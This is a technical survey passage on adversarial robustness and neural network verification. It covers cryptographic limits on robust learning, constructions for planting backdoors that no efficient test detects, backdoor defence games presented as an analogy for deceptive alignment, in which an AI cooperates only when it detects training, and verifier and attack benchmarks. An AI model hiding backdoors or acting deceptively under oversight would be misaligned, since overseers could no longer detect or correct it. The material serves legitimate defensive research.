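A cryptographic construction by Degwekar and colleagues applies to every efficient algorithm if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. One-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function F_k is a fast program with a secret key k, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses without the key. For each example, the construction draws a random string r and uses an error-correcting code to encode the pair (r, F_k(r)) for class 0 or (r, 1 − F_k(r)) for class 1. It then puts the class label in front as a single unprotected bit.

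An ordinary learner can classify without mistakes by reading the first bit. Anyone who knows k has a fast classifier that ignores the first bit, decodes the rest and compares the result with F_k(r). This classifier withstands flips in up to an eighth of the bits. But if an attacker always sets the first bit to 0, a learner without k has to predict F_k on new strings, and can do no better than guessing. The examples contain enough information to identify k, but finding it takes too long. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so if k has 256 bits, 300 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. This result applies to random examples from a single source, whereas the Σ₂P-hardness of finding robust weights concerns the worst case.

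Such a failure to learn robustly would make some cryptography possible. Suppose that a task has an efficient robust classifier, but one efficient attack defeats every classifier that a polynomial-time learner can produce. Applying the attack to inputs from each class gives two distributions that barely overlap, because the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficiently trained program can tell them apart. By a known theorem, such a pair can be used to build a one-way function, which is enough for encryption with a shared key.

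Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if image data could be used to build cryptography. They therefore offer the optimistic reading that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient way to train one, which nobody has found yet. I give this limited weight. The theorem requires a single attack that defeats every trained classifier, so it doesn't apply if each classifier has its own weakness. Most cryptographers also believe that one-way functions exist, so finding one in image data would be odd but wouldn't contradict anything.

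### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Whoever trains a classifier can also plant a weakness in it deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

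One construction works for any classifier. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the original network. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, the check determines the output. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, so black-box tests can't feasibly detect the change. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check.

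A second construction withstands white-box inspection, but the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output weights. In one version, each hidden unit computes the cosine of 2π times a weighted sum, so adding 1/2 to the sum reverses the unit's sign. The company draws the weights so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every sum by almost exactly a whole number plus 1/2, which reverses the sign of every unit and therefore of the network's output. Distinguishing these weights from weights drawn without tampering would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A similar construction for ReLU units relies on a different hardness assumption. In both, the company uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random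 numbers.

This is a problem for anyone who has to certify a network obtained from others. Suppose a training method of this type produces networks with no adversarial inputs. No efficient test can distinguish these safe networks from backdoored copies in which every input has an adversarial input nearby. An efficient certifier that approved the safe networks and rejected the backdoored ones would be such a test, so it can't exist. An efficient certifier that never approves an unsafe network must therefore withhold approval from nearly all the safe ones as well.

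This result, unlike the Σ₂P-completeness of trigger detection, means that a dishonest trainer can produce a hard case at will. No one has proved this for networks in which gradient descent adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

The bank's obvious remedies are incomplete. Training the network further may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent changes none of its weights. A proof that the company followed the agreed procedure helps only if it also covers the random numbers the procedure uses. Averaging the classifier's output over random noise around each input protects against changes much smaller than the noise. However, a company that knows the noise level can plan to use larger changes, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

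### Defence when chance picks the trigger

The defender's position improves if the attacker can't choose the trigger and the defender only has to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this game for a class of functions F that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f in F.
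2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in F that disagrees with f at x*, but on at most a share ε of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. It is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves this whenever ε is below 1 over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

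The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, the attacker could put the odd behaviour into f and remove it in f*, and the defender would have no way to tell whether a function had gained a backdoor or lost one.

If the defender has unlimited time, defence works with confidence close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, suppose that d is 10 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict its answer on the input under test. The chance that f and f* disagree on any of the 200,000 is at most 1/5, so the prediction usually agrees with f even at the trigger. The defender repeats this 2,000 times with new random inputs and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the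 suspect function's answer. By the bound in the proof, the chance of a wrong decision is below 0.02%.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient learner for F exists, it can replace that method, so any class F that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently.

Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it goes deeper than 30 with probability below one in a million. At the trigger, f and f* reach leaves with different answers, and they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If those leaves have depths a and b, f and f* disagree on at least a 2^(−a−b) share of inputs. When ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, a + b must exceed 60, so at least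 one leaf is deeper than 30. It is almost certainly the one in f*, because x* was drawn at random after the attacker chose f. The defender only has to run the tree once and check the leaf's depth.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, given two equally long programs with the same behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which one was rewritten. The attacker uses an obfuscated pseudorandom function as f, and makes f* by fixing the opposite answer at x*. All the answers look random, so the wrong one doesn't stand out, and obfuscation hides the special treatment of x*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reports that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters on the prompts and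 outputs of language models also face computational barriers.

Christiano and colleagues found an artificial class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, in a model where programs can consult a truly random function. They left open whether a natural class has this property, and their candidate is the class of polynomial-size Boolean formulas. This class is not efficiently learnable if a standard problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination of input values with probability at least 1/8 when the formula's inputs are random. This is an obstacle to detecting backdoors by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination.

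They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the inputs on which such a system misbehaves need not be random. Retraining a copy is also an unsatisfying defence if training produced the deception. They have more hope for methods like the depth check, which examine how a function computed its answer.

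### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes cancel a backdoor without detecting it, even when the attacker chooses the input. The idea comes from a method that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose, for example, that the true label is the parity of certain input bits, that a network is right on 99% of random inputs, and that an attacker has planted an error at x. The defender draws a random string r and runs the network on r and on a second string, made by flipping each bit of x where r has a 1. If both answers are correct, the label of x is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. Each string on its own is uniformly random, so both answers are correct with probability at least 98%. After 21 repetitions, the majority result is wrong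 with probability below one in a trillion, whichever x the attacker chose.

Averaging over noise lacks this guarantee because it uses only inputs near x, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer. The two random strings usually lie far from x. The method that uses them also needs only black-box access, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the defender can rebuild an entire clean model if the true labels are close to a combination of a limited number of parities, as they are for shallow decision trees. They also prove that the defender can correct the output for one input at a time if the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs. The corrected outputs are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor,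 though they may not match the true labels exactly.

These proofs make strong assumptions about the true labels, though they assume nothing about the network except accuracy that the defender can test. In the parity example, the defender can work out the label of any input from the labels of two random inputs, but no comparable rule is known for photographs.

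## Certified bounds computed on actual networks

The hardness proofs rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, but verifiers can prove properties of some networks with millions of weights. Verifiers rarely compute the exact worst-case output, because a certified bound below the failure threshold is enough.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. A weighted sum reaches its upper limit when the numbers with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. For a ReLU, the method applies max(0, z) to both limits. The four-unit network g on the unit cube gives these values:

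| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate xᵢ | 0 | 1 |
| xᵢ − 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each of the first three units | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2/3) × their sum | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fourth unit | 0 | 2/3 |
| g | −2/3 | 1 |

The true range of g is −1/6 to 1/3, so the upper limit of 1 is valid but three times too high. That limit combines the first three units at full output with the fourth unit at 0. No input produces both, because full output from the first three requires every coordinate to be 1, while an output of 0 from the fourth requires the coordinates to add up to at most 1.

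The error comes from treating numbers that depend on the same inputs as if they were independent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a smaller example. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these intervals gives a range from −4 to 4, but the sum of the two expressions is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. In a deep network such errors multiply from layer to layer.

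Splitting the allowed set on the sign of a unit's weighted sum removes some of the error. Take the part of the cube where every xᵢ is at least 1/2. The first three units are active there, and so is the fourth, because the sum S of the coordinates is at least 3/2. The network is therefore linear:

g(x) = (2/3)(S − 3/2) − (S − 1)/3 = S/3 − 2/3.

Its maximum on this part is exactly 1/3, at S = 3. Interval bounds on the same part still give 5/6, because they ignore that all four units share their inputs. Finding the exact maximum requires adding up each input's coefficients before substituting the limits.

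### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of these coefficients even when some signs are unknown. Call a unit unstable if its weighted sum z can be negative or positive within the allowed set, say between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the function's values at l and u. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable unit with whichever of its lines gives a valid bound. This produces one linear function of the input that is never below the network's output. Its maximum over a box is easy to find by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range gives the larger value.

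In g, the upper line for each of the first three units is xᵢ/2, so together they contribute at most S/3. The fourth unit has a negative weight, so an upper bound on g needs its lower line, λ(S − 1)/3. The result is

g(x) ≤ (1 − λ)S/3 + λ/3,

which is largest at S = 3, where it equals 1 − 2λ/3. With λ = 0 the bound is 1, no better than intervals, and with λ = 1 it is 1/3, the true maximum. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slope λ of every unstable unit by gradient steps. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search for good slopes can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

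### Branch and bound

The best slopes don't always give the true maximum. The 32-unit network that encodes all eight clauses on three variables has a maximum of 7/3. With the best lines for every unit, the relaxed output of a block is min(S, 1)/3, where S is now the sum of the clause's three literals. This is the block's output without its penalty for fractional inputs, so the relaxed network reaches 8/3 at the centre of the cube. A verifier using only this relaxation therefore can't prove that the network's output never exceeds 5/2.

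Branch and bound handles such cases by splitting:

1. Search for a violating input with an attack program, and stop if it finds one.
2. Compute a bound for the whole allowed set, and stop if the bound proves the property.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable unit, and split the set into the part where its sum is at least 0 and the part where it is at most 0.
4. Bound each part separately, and go on splitting the parts that remain unproved.

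In the example, splitting at x₁ = 1/2 fixes the sign of eight units, but the bound for each half is still 8/3. In the half with larger x₁, the relaxed network reaches 8/3 at (1, 1/2, 1/2). Splitting both halves again at x₂ = 1/2 gives four parts, each with a bound of 7/3. This is below 5/2, so four linear bounds prove the property for infinitely many inputs. Each further split can double the number of parts, and a formula with 300 variables may need exponentially many parts.

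Splitting on a unit deep inside the network produces a part with a complicated shape, which the verifier α,β-CROWN avoids working with directly. On the part where z ≥ 0, the output can't exceed the output plus βz for any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on this sum over the original box is also valid for the part. The verifier adjusts β together with the slopes. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this lets a graphics processor bound thousands of parts at once, without solving a linear program for each.

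### The convex relaxation barrier

Before branch and bound became dominant, much research went into finding better lines to bound activation functions. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this work had a common limit. It defined the best relaxation possible when each nonlinear operation is relaxed separately, which for a ReLU is the triangle between the upper line and the function itself. It also proved that a family of methods based on the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, which had looked stronger, can't do better than this relaxation for ReLU and most other common activation functions.

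Salman and colleagues computed the best relaxation exactly on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The relaxation certified only slightly larger balls than an existing fast method. Attack programs found adversarial inputs at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The true smallest adversarial distance lies between the two, so part of this gap may exist because the attacks missed closer adversarial inputs. But where they could compare the relaxation's bounds on the error rate with the results of an exact verifier, much of the gap remained.

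The eight-clause network shows why better lines can't help. The best relaxation gives an upper bound of 8/3 both for this network and for its satisfiable partner, whose true maximum is 8/3, so no method below the barrier can distinguish the two.

Salman and colleagues list several approaches that their limit doesn't cover: relaxing several units jointly, semidefinite programming (which also constrains products of the units' values), bounding the Lipschitz constant near the input, and combining relaxation with exact search. Current verifiers mostly use the last approach. They also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every violating input satisfies but some points of the relaxed problem don't. For instance, once the search has ruled out violations with both x₁ and x₂ above 1/2, the verifier can exclude that combination everywhere else, including in parts of the search where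 it has fixed neither sign.

### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

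Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The organiser Andrew Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of two lower-placed tools.

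The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 instances in 24 regular benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 92%. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

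| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Instances | Time limit for each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Random logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | about 100 s | 100% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average | 100% |
| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
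| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |

Verification methods have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each. The original experiments in 2017 took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, many in a few seconds, although on newer hardware.

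A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers multiply together values computed from the input, which is harder to relax than a ReLU, and the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed every image that a simple linear relaxation could certify.

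Participants propose benchmarks and vote on which to include, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose 7 of the 24. Proposers also have to choose networks that some tool can handle within a total budget of about six hours. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often verification succeeds on networks in general.

### Wrong answers

A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed counterexample, because the competition doesn't yet require evidence that another program could verify. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

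For the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for Vibecheck and PyRAT, one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 10 for ACT, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Most of Agate's came from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's error and eight of NeuralSAT's were on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Some of the successes are also uncertain. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, but the benchmark's correct answers are unknown, so ACT's result may be a real advance or a mistake. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches near the extreme outputs, received full scores on two benchmarks even though its developer describes its safety claims as unsound, because it can report that a property holds when it has only failed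 to find a violation.

Verifiers can be tested on networks whose robustness has been proved mathematically. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 such instances, built in nine ways. One construction uses pairs of ReLU units with inputs s + b and s + c, where b > c. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative, but a relaxation that treats the units separately may fail to show this. For s between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = 0, the best linear bounds on the separate units give a lower bound of −0.45 on the difference. With many such pairs, the relaxation can fail to certify a robust network.

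Another construction computes a network's exact smallest adversarial distance, then sets the allowed radius just below it. Others map the whole box to a single point and feed that point to a large network, or shrink every change from layer to layer.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a machine with 32 processor cores, with a limit of ten minutes per instance.

| Verifier | All instances (225) | Paired convolutional units (46) | Radius just below the exact limit (31) | Units that are never inactive together (14) |
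|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 36 | 19 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 35 | 27 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 36 | 19 | 14 |
| Marabou | 122 | 34 | 19 | 2 |
| nnenum | 105 | 31 | 24 | 0 |

The totals differ partly because some tools don't support certain designs, such as attention layers and polynomial networks. But the ranking also changes between designs that all five tools support. No tool was best on everything, so a verifier's competition score doesn't predict how it will do on a network with an unusual structure.

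Several verifiers also reported adversarial inputs that don't exist, especially when the allowed radius was 99.9% of the exact limit. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. In a separate test, a popular verifier made a worse error. It certified some networks known to be unsafe because of a bug in how it handled properties joined by "or", which its developers have since fixed. The experiments on floating-point arithmetic showed that rounding can also invalidate a certificate for the program that actually runs.

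### Memory on one and two processors

Verification needs much more memory than running the network, because the program stores the coefficients of the linear bounds as well as the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether two graphics processors could share the memory load, using two methods used to train large models.

In the first method, each processor holds half of every weight matrix and half of the bound coefficients. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. With more layers, however, the program had to use interval bounds for some of the intermediate units. On a network with six layers of 256 units, the final bounds changed by up to 792, so they were still valid but far too loose to be useful.

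The second method stores half the weights on each processor and assembles each full matrix just before use. Its bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks.

This saving disappeared under branch and bound. In a test on a digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes while the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, because every part of the allowed set needs its own slopes for every unit. Splitting the weights between processors still left each one using about 1.54 gigabytes at peak. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead. That would let a verifier handle more parts at once, but it wouldn't reduce the number of parts the proof needs.

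### Why many instances are feasible

Competition instances are easier than the networks in the hardness proofs in several ways.

When a network violates a property, a counterexample is usually easy to find. The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits the problem into subproblems. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, although both tools compute their bounds with the same software library. Most of this difference comes from branch and bound and cutting planes, but the proposers of some benchmarks had filtered out the properties that SuperSimple can prove.

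Small allowed sets also leave fewer unstable units to split on. The property usually holds with some margin, so the verifier often has to fix only a few of these units before the bound falls below the threshold.

Verifiers could solve even the benchmark that encodes logical formulas. It uses the same idea as the hardness proofs, but its formulas are random and have at most 100 variables. Programs for 3-SAT also solve many formulas of this size quickly, which no theorem rules out.

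The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how the network represents its function as well as on the function itself. One competition benchmark uses existing networks rewritten to compute the same functions with more unstable units. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

Salman and colleagues note that an exact verifier was fast on networks trained to have good relaxed bounds and much slower on normally trained ones. This method, called certified training, adds a certified bound on the worst-case error to the training loss. Gradient descent then moves towards weights for which the bound is tight. Networks trained this way are usually less accurate on unaltered images.

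Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. The competition report gives these values for networks that it describes as state of the art, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and max-norm limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
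|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. For changes of up to 2/255, the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. A faster verifier could raise the certified figure without any change to the network.

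### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks too large for these verifiers, without examining the weights. It builds a new classifier that runs the original on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most common label. Salman and colleagues say that their barrier does not apply to this method, and note that its certificates hold only with high probability.

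Suppose that the most common label has probability p > 1/2 under the noise. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change with a 2-norm below

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. To see why, consider the set of inputs to which the original classifier gives this label. The noise around the image lands in this set with probability p. An adversary who moves the image by a distance r wants this probability to fall as far as possible. Of all sets with probability p, the one that loses most is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the move, and its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This remains above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

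With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The proof makes no assumption about the original network, which could have billions of weights and any design. This guarantee is consistent with the query-counting bounds, which assume an opponent can hide a narrow bump between the queries. Averaging over noise flattens such bumps, so the smoothed classifier's slope has a known limit.

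The probability p has to be estimated from samples, which limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Raising the radius to 3 would take about seven billion copies. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p.

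The guarantee becomes weak when we convert it to a limit per pixel. If each of d numbers changes by δ, the 2-norm of the change is δ√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 numbers, and √d is about 388, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of only about 0.003 to every number, which is less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 numbers, the same radius allows about 0.021, or five steps. To cover the common limit of 8/255 on the larger image with p = 0.99, the noise would need σ = 5.2, although brightness only runs from 0 to 1.

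For a fixed σ and p, the max-norm guarantee therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This limit is tight for the half-space classifier that compares average brightness with a threshold, because a uniform change only slightly above the limit reverses its smoothed answer. Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise guaranteeing a fixed max-norm radius for every classifier must have a typical size that grows at least in proportion to √d in almost every pixel. The proof covers arbitrary classifiers, so it leaves open whether a method that uses the structure of a particular network could do better.

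Smoothing has nevertheless produced certificates for full-size ImageNet classifiers, which the competition's 18 VGG-16 instances do not provide. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification, and reported a certified accuracy of 71% for changes with a 2-norm of up to 0.5. A change of that size can alter every colour value in the image by a third of a brightness step, or a single colour value of one pixel by half of the full brightness range. The 71% on ImageNet therefore covers a very different set of changes from the 35.49% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the larger images are easier to protect.

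## Attack experiments and what they can establish

An attack program gives a lower bound on the worst-case output, while a verifier gives an upper bound. The attack searches the allowed set and returns the input with the highest failure score it found. Anyone can confirm that score with a single forward pass, so the worst-case output is at least that high. If the score counts as a failure, that input is adversarial, and the smallest adversarial distance is at most the distance to it. If the search finds no failure, inputs it didn't try may still cause one.

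### Projected gradient ascent

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the failure score uphill. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual version for a max-norm ball:

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input.
3. Move each coordinate by a fixed step, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
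4. If a coordinate has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The unit cube is the max-norm ball of radius 1/2 around its centre, so the procedure also works on the four-unit network g, whose maximum is 1/3. Here are two runs with a step of 0.25:

| Repetitions | First run | g | Second run | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.03 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.07 |
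| 1 | (0.85, 0.05, 0) | 0.23 | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.05, 0) | 0.32 | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0 |

The second run ends on the plateau described earlier. All four units are inactive there, so the gradient is exactly zero and further repetitions change nothing.

Random restarts solve the problem for g. A coordinate that starts above 1/2 always climbs to 1, and one that starts below 1/2 never rises, so a run misses the maximum only if all three start below 1/2. That happens one time in eight, so the chance that ten independent runs all miss is about one in a billion.

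Restarts help less on larger networks. One example is a network that adds the outputs of a hundred copies of g, each with its own three inputs. A run reaches 7/8 of this network's maximum output on average, but it reaches the maximum itself with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, less than two in a million. An attack can therefore come close to the worst-case output and still miss every failure if the failure threshold is just below the maximum.

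### Defences that only hindered the search

A defence can score well because it removes adversarial inputs or because it makes them harder to find. Suppose a network rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth before computing g. Its output is then a series of flat steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient ascent never leaves its starting point. But the input (1, 0, 0) still gives 1/3, and an attacker can find it by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

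The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. It may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness to the network or the input. Or it may evaluate a network many times in a row, so that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes enormous.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) presents attack techniques for three types of obfuscated gradients and circumvents seven of the nine defences it examines from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvents thirteen more published defences. Their designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence under test, but the tests were incomplete. No single strategy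 worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Standard attacks

Researchers needed a common test to catch at least the weakest evaluations. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune, one of which doesn't use gradients. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under this suite. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. Defenders can also tailor their defences to a fixed suite, so the organisers welcome results from adaptive attacks run by other researchers.

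The choice of attack can considerably change a network's measured accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method for CIFAR-10 reached 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient ascent, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Networks trained only against a one-step attack with perturbations of up to 16/255 correctly classified 74.61% of unaltered images but none of the images altered by AutoAttack.

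The difference is smaller for networks trained against stronger attacks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give these figures for four networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 4/255:

| Network | Unaltered images | 100 gradient steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
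| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

A sample of 1,000 images gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so scores from different samples are hard to compare. An attack score is a strict upper limit on robust accuracy only for the images in the sample.

### The leading scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 RobustBench entries in July 2026. The leading network for CIFAR-10 had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255, and the leading network for ImageNet had 62.12% with changes of up to 4/255. The newest entry dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may lack more recent results.

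These networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 leader classified 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 78.8% and 91.0%.

Both leaders use a modification from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which replaces internal values close to their average with that average. On ImageNet this raised the score of an existing Swin-L network from 59.56% to 62.12% without retraining. The modification makes the network's response flat in places, so some of the gain could arise because adversarial inputs are harder to find, not because there are fewer of them. AutoAttack's gradient-free component partly guards against this.

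The underlying networks come from adversarial training, which attacks each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Because the attack finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, adversarial training reduces that lower bound, whereas certified training reduces an upper bound.

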